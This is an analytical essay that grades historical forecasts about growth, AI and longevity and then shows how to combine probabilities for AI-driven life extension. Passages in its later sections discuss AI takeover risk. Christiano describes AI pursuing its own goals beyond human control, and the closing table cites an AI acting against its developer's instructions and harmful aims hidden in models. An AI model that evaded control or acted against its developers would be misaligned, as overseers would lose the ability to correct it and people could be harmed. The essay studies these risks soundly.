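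The economists' growth forecasts for the rest of this decade look sound even if the scenario writers are right about AI. Their first forecast covers 2025–29, so AI that could do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 would have only two years to raise the average. Companies would also have to adopt it, and physical work would still require robots. The forecasts for 2050 are much harder to accept if rapid progress does happen. For them to be right, businesses would have to leave cheap, reliable machines partly unused for twenty years, and the written answers give better reasons for some delay than for one that long.

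Readers can test this before 2050. Economists estimate that AI assisted about 3% of working hours in 2024, and they expect 10% in 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid. If the share passes 24% well before 2030, AI is spreading faster than they assumed even for the most capable systems they considered.

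## Check how earlier predictions of this kind turned out

People have been predicting widespread abundance, thinking machines and very long lives for about a century. The dates given for some of those predictions have passed, so we can check them now, but we can't yet check the economists' forecasts for 2050.

Anyone who already knows the outcome can read an old prediction in a way that makes its author look brilliant or foolish. A fair assessor therefore writes down the exact wording, the deadline and the measure before looking anything up, then marks everything the author predicted, including the predictions nobody quotes. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, does this with its own forecasts. It made 69 between 2018 and 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

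A correct prediction also means little if it was easy to make, so it helps to compare it with a simple rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". If the forecaster gave a probability, researchers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Giving 90% to something that happens scores 0.01, and giving it 10% scores 0.81. Most of the famous old predictions came without probabilities, so we can judge whether they were right but not how confident the forecasters were.

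### Keynes on income and hours

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He also expected people to share out what little work was left, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. Both predictions are for 2030. He didn't say which countries were progressive, but income per person and average paid hours in Britain and the United States are fair measures.

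Keynes's income forecast has already come true. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, finds that British output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level. ArtsJournal (2023) puts American income per person in 2022 at about six times its 1922 level. Keynes had assumed there would be no important wars and no important increase in population, but both occurred. A strict reader could therefore call the forecast void, but it seems fairer to count it as correct.

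Keynes's forecast was also close to an extrapolation. He noted that technical efficiency was growing by more than 1% a year and supposed that capital might grow by 2% a year. If capital gets a weight of one-third, as economists often assume, those rates raise output per person about fivefold in a century.

Keynes's forecast for working hours went well beyond the trend. *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) reports that the American working week shrank from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. Another fall of 22 hours would have brought it to 25 by 2030, and another fall of the same percentage would have brought it to 32. The decline had to speed up for Keynes to be right, but it slowed down. Crafts's figures for British men, which account for holidays by averaging hours over the whole year, show a drop from 48 hours a week in 1931 to about 35 in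 2011.

Economists have several explanations. Higher pay lets people afford more time off, but it also means they lose more income for each hour they take. New products gave people more to want, and many people want to keep up with their neighbours. Keynes recognised that the desire to outdo others might be insatiable, but he expected people to turn to other things once their basic needs were met. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality, because the well-off took most of the gains after the 1980s. Inequality can't be the whole explanation, since Crafts reports that highly educated British men now do slightly more paid work a day than the least educated, whereas they used to do less.

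Crafts also shows how much the verdict on Keynes depends on the measure. In 1931 a 20-year-old British man could expect to spend 38.5% of his remaining waking hours in paid work. By 2011 the figure was 22.8%. His expected lifetime hours of leisure and housework rose by 58%, which Crafts thinks is more than Keynes would have predicted. About two-thirds of that gain comes in retirement, and people have to work longer weeks earlier in life to fund it. But Keynes's prediction was about the working week, and by that measure he was wrong.

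His mistake is good evidence against the idea that people will choose to stop working once they are rich enough. It is weaker evidence about whether machines will take the jobs, because employers still needed people throughout this period.

### Simon and Kurzweil on machines

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. The prediction was clearly worded, with a deadline of 1985, and it was wrong. Robots still cannot do every manual job. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

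Simon's less famous predictions were better. In the same book he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work and in services that depend on meeting face to face. Those are still among the hardest jobs to automate.

Ray Kurzweil has published enough dated predictions to measure how often he was right. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions he had made in 1999 about 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and claimed 86% accuracy by counting the first two groups. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the 1999 predictions independently. They judged a little under half of those for 2009 to be true or mostly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, volunteers judged about a quarter of the predictions true or mostly true and more than half outright false.

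Much of the disagreement is about whether a prediction counts as correct if the technology existed but most people didn't use it. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition worked by then, but most people still typed. A lenient grader can give credit for the technology, although the prediction was about what most people would do.

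The volunteers' marks don't settle Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that computers would match human intelligence by 2029. Many researchers in 1999 thought that date was absurdly early, but the median forecast on Metaculus for AGI, by the site's own fairly weak definition, is now April 2030. Kurzweil may turn out to be roughly right about the date that matters most to his argument, despite his poor record on how people would live in the meantime.

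### The dates for escape velocity

Aubrey de Grey and Kurzweil have both given dates for longevity escape velocity, and none of those dates has arrived. De Grey's 2004 essay gave only a wide range. In 2011 he told Reuters that there was an even chance of bringing ageing under decisive medical control within about 25 years, and in 2021 he gave an even chance of escape velocity by 2036, so his date stayed about the same for a decade. Kurzweil's has slipped a little, from about 2029 in a 2016 interview to the early 2030s in 2024.

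De Grey's ten-year forecast for tripling the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice should have been easier to check. Nobody has done it, but his programme never received the $100 million a year that the forecast assumed. Investors have since put billions of dollars into other companies that study ageing, so a critic could say the condition was met and the forecast failed. De Grey could reply that those companies are not attempting the repairs he proposed, but he should have specified beforehand whose spending counted.

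Even the predictions with later dates may be hard to test. Kurzweil expects the most diligent and best-informed people to reach escape velocity first, but no statistics office publishes separate death rates for that group. De Grey gave only a 50% chance of success by 2036, so a failure by then wouldn't refute him either.

### When forecasters expected too little

Over the last five years, most forecasters have erred in the opposite direction from Simon, expecting AI advances later than they came. His error is therefore not enough reason to discount every early date for AI.

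In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that machine learning researchers did better in the second year of Steinhardt's contest, while superforecasters kept predicting scores that were too low.

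The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides more detailed evidence. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war, and asked them 172 questions. In September 2025 it published their accuracy on the 38 questions that had been settled by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

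| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The chance of all four results happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so the superforecasters gave this outcome at most a 2.3% chance. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000. The results weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all four.

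The same people expected too much of green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median still did not beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. These results cover only questions that came due within three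 years.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better at short range. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. Their median forecast for the score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also fairly close on most other tests. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, when it was actually $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, three times the actual share.

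*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers a wider range of forecasters. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI did so in 2026. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were generally a little too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

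### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that begins in 2022. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Kokotajlo foresaw that companies would turn text predictors into chatbots, then let them write notes to themselves before answering, and then combine them into agents that use computers. He got the order right and the timing nearly right. He also expected training runs to cost over $100 million and revenue to cover such costs from 2023. His story underestimated how many people would talk to chatbots by 2026, putting the number in the hundreds of millions, but it was about right in predicting no effect on GDP. He cites his prediction of no self-driving cars as a sign of restraint, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers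 in several American cities.

He was wrong mostly about society and factories. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and thought liberals and conservatives would move to entirely separate technology. He thought new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024, but it got worse. He also expected developers to make agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research instead.

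One reader checked all 35 testable claims the 2021 essay made about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 fully right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The share judged fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. That record is impressive for a story written before the AI boom, but it comes from a single essay that people remember because it did well. *AI 2027* drew attention partly because of that record, while the 2021 scenarios that failed are mostly ignored.

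Progress has so far been slower than *AI 2027* forecast. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the forecast was a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

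The 65% is an average across categories of prediction, which the team used because seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%. They also admitted that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario said it would by mid-2026.

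A pace of 70–90% is very good for such a detailed story, but only the early part has been checked so far. The bold claims, that AI will take over AI research and soon become superintelligent, start in 2027. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* covers more technological change in fewer years than his 2021 essay did, so readers should expect it to be less accurate.

### Errors by type of claim

| Type of claim | Expected too much or too soon | About right | Expected too little or too late |
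|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Simon; Kurzweil for 2019; *AI 2027*, slightly | Epoch AI's survey for 2025 | Steinhardt's contest; the tournament; AI researchers on mathematics |
| Who uses or worries about AI | Propaganda; public concern | | Company revenue; number of chatbot users |
| Building physical things | Chip factories; cheap green hydrogen; carbon capture | | |
| The economy | Keynes on hours | Keynes on income; no AI effect on GDP by 2026 | |
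| Lifespan | | | Limits on life expectancy |

The lifespan row contains only sceptics' predictions, because no predicted date for escape velocity has arrived yet. Crafts adds another example of a limit set too low, a well-known British forecast from 1935 that life expectancy would peak at 68.3 years in 1965. The forecast was almost exactly right about the 1960s, but British men's life expectancy then kept rising and reached 79 by 2011.

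The sample is too small to firmly support the conclusion that forecasters now expect too little of AI and too much of the physical world. That conclusion would fit the early steps of the popular story and count against the later ones. Only three of the cases involve physical construction, and two of those aren't about AI. If errors in either direction were equally likely, all three would point the same way a quarter of the time by chance. There are many AI benchmarks, but most reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress, so they aren't independent evidence.

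Selection distorts the table too. Simon's prediction is famous because it was wrong, and Kokotajlo's because much of it was right. The direction of an error may also depend on who made the forecast. Nearly all the forecasts that predicted AI abilities too early are from individuals with a vision to promote, while those that predicted them too late are from panels and surveys. Readers could therefore reasonably expect Musk's dates to be early and a panel's dates for AI ability to be late, but they can't calculate from the record by how many years.

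### Forecasts more than ten years ahead

Very little is known about how accurate long-range forecasts are. When the researcher Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence in 2019, he found that most old forecasts were too vague to score and that few included probabilities. In 2023, Philip Tetlock, who discovered the superforecasters, and his colleagues published one of the rare direct tests. They scored predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

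Progress in research may be easier to predict than politics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that computer hardware, genomics and solar energy have improved at regular rates. Keynes's income forecast succeeded for a similar reason. Steady rates are little help in predicting the end of work or ageing, because either would require a break from past trends.

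A good record on short-range forecasts may not carry over to long-range ones, because short-range questions hardly test the judgements that matter later. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 3% and another says 1%. Over a single year, their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0004, and it would take more than a thousand independent questions to tell reliably which was better. Over thirty years, the same two beliefs imply a 60% and a 26% chance that the event happens at least once.

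The tournament's simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who habitually bets on the status quo can therefore build an excellent record and still be badly wrong about the next few decades. A few early hits also don't show that people who make bold predictions can tell which trends will break.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared tournament participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Some long-range estimates may still be better than others, but three years of results could not show which. The next questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

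## Combine the steps into one probability

A headline such as "AI will defeat ageing by 2044" combines several predictions. Developers must build human-level AI, they must do it in time, and medicine must then advance very quickly. The whole can never be more likely than one of its parts, but people often think it is because each added detail makes the story easier to picture.

### Why a detailed story feels likelier

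In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was outspoken, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of the students, but it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

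Some students may not have thought hard. The error rate fell to 56% when others could win $10 by betting on one of the statements, and *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) also found fewer errors with small rewards. But professionals make the mistake too. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, averaging 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the combination had to be less likely.

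The invasion gave the forecasters a cause for the diplomatic break. It is easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than to judge how likely both are together. Readers can make the same error at every step of the popular story about superintelligence. A reader who pictures a superintelligence finds it easy to believe that it would cure ageing, and may forget to ask how likely it is to exist.

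People make the error less often when they count cases. On a question about age and heart attacks, 65% of students made it when they answered in percentages, but 25% did when they answered for a group of 100 men. The rate fell to 11% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

### From 100 futures to 13

The rule for combining steps is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

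The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Metaculus gave a 65% chance that radical life extension becomes widely available within five years of AGI's arrival. Out of 100 imagined futures, 80 have AGI this century, 20 have it by 2039, and 13 also have the treatment by 2044. The combined probability is therefore 13%, but this estimate has several faults.

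The panel's definition of AGI is much more demanding than the set of tests Metaculus uses. Using Metaculus for both inputs would avoid this mismatch. In October 2026 Metaculus gave a 75% chance of AGI by October 2036. Multiplying that by 65% gives a 49% chance of radical life extension by October 2041, almost four times the original answer.

That figure is hard to reconcile with another forecast on the same site, a 58% chance that medicine will add at least 25 years to average lifespans by 2067. Either the forecasters took "radical" life extension to mean a much smaller gain, or the 65% is too high. When a direct forecast exists, comparing the product with it is a useful check.

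The 13% also combines one group's caution about AGI with another group's optimism about medicine, and perhaps nobody holds both views. With the earlier Metaculus figure of 35% for life extension, the result would be 7%. The expert panel's figure would probably be lower still. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* puts the panel's median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if AI progresses rapidly and 85 if it progresses slowly, compared with 79 now. People who expected radical life extension for everyone by 2044 would be unlikely to forecast an average of only 95 in 2100.

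The steps aren't independent, either. Suppose two forecasters are equally credible. The first gives AGI by 2039 a 60% chance and life extension a 70% chance of following, or 42% for both. The second gives 5% and 10%, or 0.5% for both. The average of their combined forecasts is about 21%, but averaging each step before multiplying gives 32.5% × 40%, or 13%. Averaging the steps first is wrong because if AGI does arrive by 2039, the first forecaster was probably right about technology, and that forecaster's view of medicine should then count for more.

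### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying can also make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying those six chances gives about 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

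Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and describes three errors behind it. People don't revise their view of the world enough when they imagine the earlier steps succeeding. They overlook other ways to reach the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a longer list of steps produces a smaller answer. Seven steps give a combined probability of 0.8% at 50% each, 21% at 80% and 48% at 90%.

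Yudkowsky recommends never estimating a probability by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. He had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of his own chances of being revived after being frozen as a bad example, and Kaufman disagrees. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other likely route to revival. He adds that businesses routinely multiply steps to predict how many visitors will become customers, and that this works better than guessing the total. Kaufman has the better case, because two examples can't discredit a method, but he accepts that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding and fully take that into account when estimating the later ones.

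For the popular story, this means estimating the chance of defeating ageing assuming AI is already better than any biologist. It also means dropping unnecessary steps. Explosive growth may not need an intelligence explosion, so someone estimating the chance of abundance shouldn't automatically multiply by the chance of one.

The total should also include futures in which the treatment arrives by another route. In the worked example, 80 of the 100 futures have no AGI by 2039. If researchers still developed the treatment by 2044 in 5% of those, that would add four futures and raise the total from 13% to 17%.

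*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, which is to overestimate the total chance by adding routes carelessly. If ten routes each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65%, not 100%. If they all depend on the same thing, such as whether anyone can repair an old brain, it could be as low as 10%.

### Three branches without a utopia

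The 13% also leaves out some of the ways things could go badly, partly because the Metaculus question excludes extinction. The best-known danger is that people lose control of AI.

| Who | What happens | By when, and on what condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Humans go extinct | Within five years of AGI | 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
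| The same expert panel | The same | By 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
| Kokotajlo | Total catastrophe | If governments adopt Plan A | About 15% |
| Christiano | AI takes over | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takes over | Within three years, at full speed | About 50% |

Paul Christiano's figures are from November 2026. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he opened his lectures by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals making the decisions, with anyone who tried to stop them as powerless as one person against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. In an interview published by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he said that if companies don't slow down, the chance of superintelligence within a year is about a third and the takeover risk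 is significantly more than 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply a chance of well over 30% that superintelligence would lead to one.

Some of the differences in the table arise because the estimates cover different events, since an AI could rule people without killing them all. But the forecasters also disagree about the risk itself. The expert panel gave a catastrophe only a 1% chance by 2030, even if progress was rapid. It made that forecast in May and June, before the evidence that alarmed Christiano.

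AI could also stay under control but serve only a few people. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that superintelligence would be extremely effective in internal political struggles, unlike nuclear weapons, which a president couldn't use to become a dictator at home. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will be authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

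Governments might also stop development. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Restricting one release would not halt development generally, though, and a general halt might only delay the benefits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take 6 to 12 months. A pause that short would hardly change a forecast for 2044.

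These branches are easy to count twice. The panel's AGI date should already allow for a halt beforehand, and the Metaculus question already requires the treatment to be widely available. Loss of control does need subtracting, at least where it ends in extinction. Kokotajlo puts its chance at 15% in a world that takes great care. If that is the chance once AGI exists, and loss of control always prevents the forecast outcome, 17 of the 20 futures with early AGI remain, and the final answer falls from 13% to 11%. At 50%, which is still below his estimate for present conditions, the answer is 6.5%.

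### Higher stakes in both directions

The abilities that would let AI cure ageing or run an economy would also make it hard to stop. Evidence that AI is becoming more powerful should therefore raise the estimates for both utopia and catastrophe. If the chance of AGI by 2039 doubled to 40%, and the chance of losing control if AGI is built stayed at 15%, the overall probability of the hopeful outcome would rise from 11% to 22% and that of losing control from 3% to 6%.

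The expert panel's forecasts follow this pattern. Its median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 is 1.65 million if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. But the panel also expects rapid progress to raise the chance of an AI catastrophe this century by eight percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, the added risk means an expected loss of at least 65 million lives. It would take nearly 60 years to offset that loss by saving 1.15 million people a year. Longer lives for everyone else would add a great deal to the benefits, so the comparison doesn't settle whether faster progress is worth the risk. But it does show why the benefits alone can't justify speed. Kokotajlo told Semafor that people who want the growth and abundance "need to avoid the risks involved".

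### Insiders and prophets

A forecast needs this arithmetic even when an insider made it. Insiders know things that others don't, such as how well unreleased models perform, so their views on the next year or two of AI deserve extra weight, but their views on drug trials or planning permission do not. Insiders also disagree with each other. Altman, who runs OpenAI, promises prosperity, while Christiano, who sits on the board of its foundation, warns of an AI takeover, though he stresses that he speaks as a private citizen.

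A motive, such as a company head's need for investors, is a reason to discount someone's confidence, but it can't make their argument wrong. Christiano's warning could hurt OpenAI's business, so a commercial motive is a poor explanation for it. But he has spent years working on AI safety, and people who choose that career tend to already think the danger is serious. Outsiders have weaknesses too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that superforecasters who gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048 in a 2022 survey lacked expertise in AI and had already been wrong about the growth of computing power.

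Other people dismiss the story because it sounds like religion. *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci, traces similarities between predictions of intelligent machines and Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world, in which believers leave a corrupt world for a perfect one and receive new bodies. *More Everything Forever* (2025), by the science writer Adam Becker, criticises Silicon Valley's visions as a promise of salvation through technology.

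The story's resemblance to religion helps explain why it spreads so easily. People would want to hear that death will end whether or not it was true, so neither the popularity of the promise nor the resemblance is evidence for or against it. People prayed for protection from smallpox for centuries before vaccines eradicated it. Becker also makes scientific objections, which need answers regardless of the resemblance. The comparison with religion also applies to predictions of doom, so anyone who uses it to dismiss Kurzweil should either dismiss Christiano too or judge both on better grounds.

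### What should change the estimate

New evidence should move an estimate according to how much likelier that evidence is if the promise will come true than if it won't. A 13% chance means odds of 13 to 87. A trial result that is four times as likely if the promise will come true multiplies those odds by four, to 52 to 87, which is a chance of about 37%.

It is best to choose the thresholds in advance. The ones below are judgements, based where possible on forecasts and trends from earlier sections. For example, the panel's median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, so growth that fast before 2035 would be a strong sign.

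| Forecast | Raise the estimate if | Lower the estimate if |
|---|---|---|
| AI soon does most cognitive work | METR's 80% time horizon reaches 40 hours by June 2027, and AI matches human experts' 77% agreement on a larger version of the TASTE test | The 80% horizon is still below 40 hours in July 2028 |
| Abundance | US output per person grows by over 5% a year for two years before 2035, without a recession just before | The 80% horizon passes 2,000 hours, but productivity growth stays below 2.5% a year for the next five years |
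| A good life without work | The share of Americans with a job stays below 51.3% for a year while the poorest tenth's resources rise | The share falls that far and the poorest tenth's resources fall too, or it is still above 55.6% five years after AGI |
| The defeat of ageing | A large trial halves death rates among 70-year-olds, or death rates over 65 in a large country fall by more than 4% a year for five years | By 2035, at least 100 drugs developed with 2026 or later AI have finished phase 2, and no more than 40% succeeded |
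| Loss of control | Before 2031, an AI acting against its developer's instructions kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Independent testers find at least 95% of the harmful aims that other researchers have deliberately hidden in leading models |
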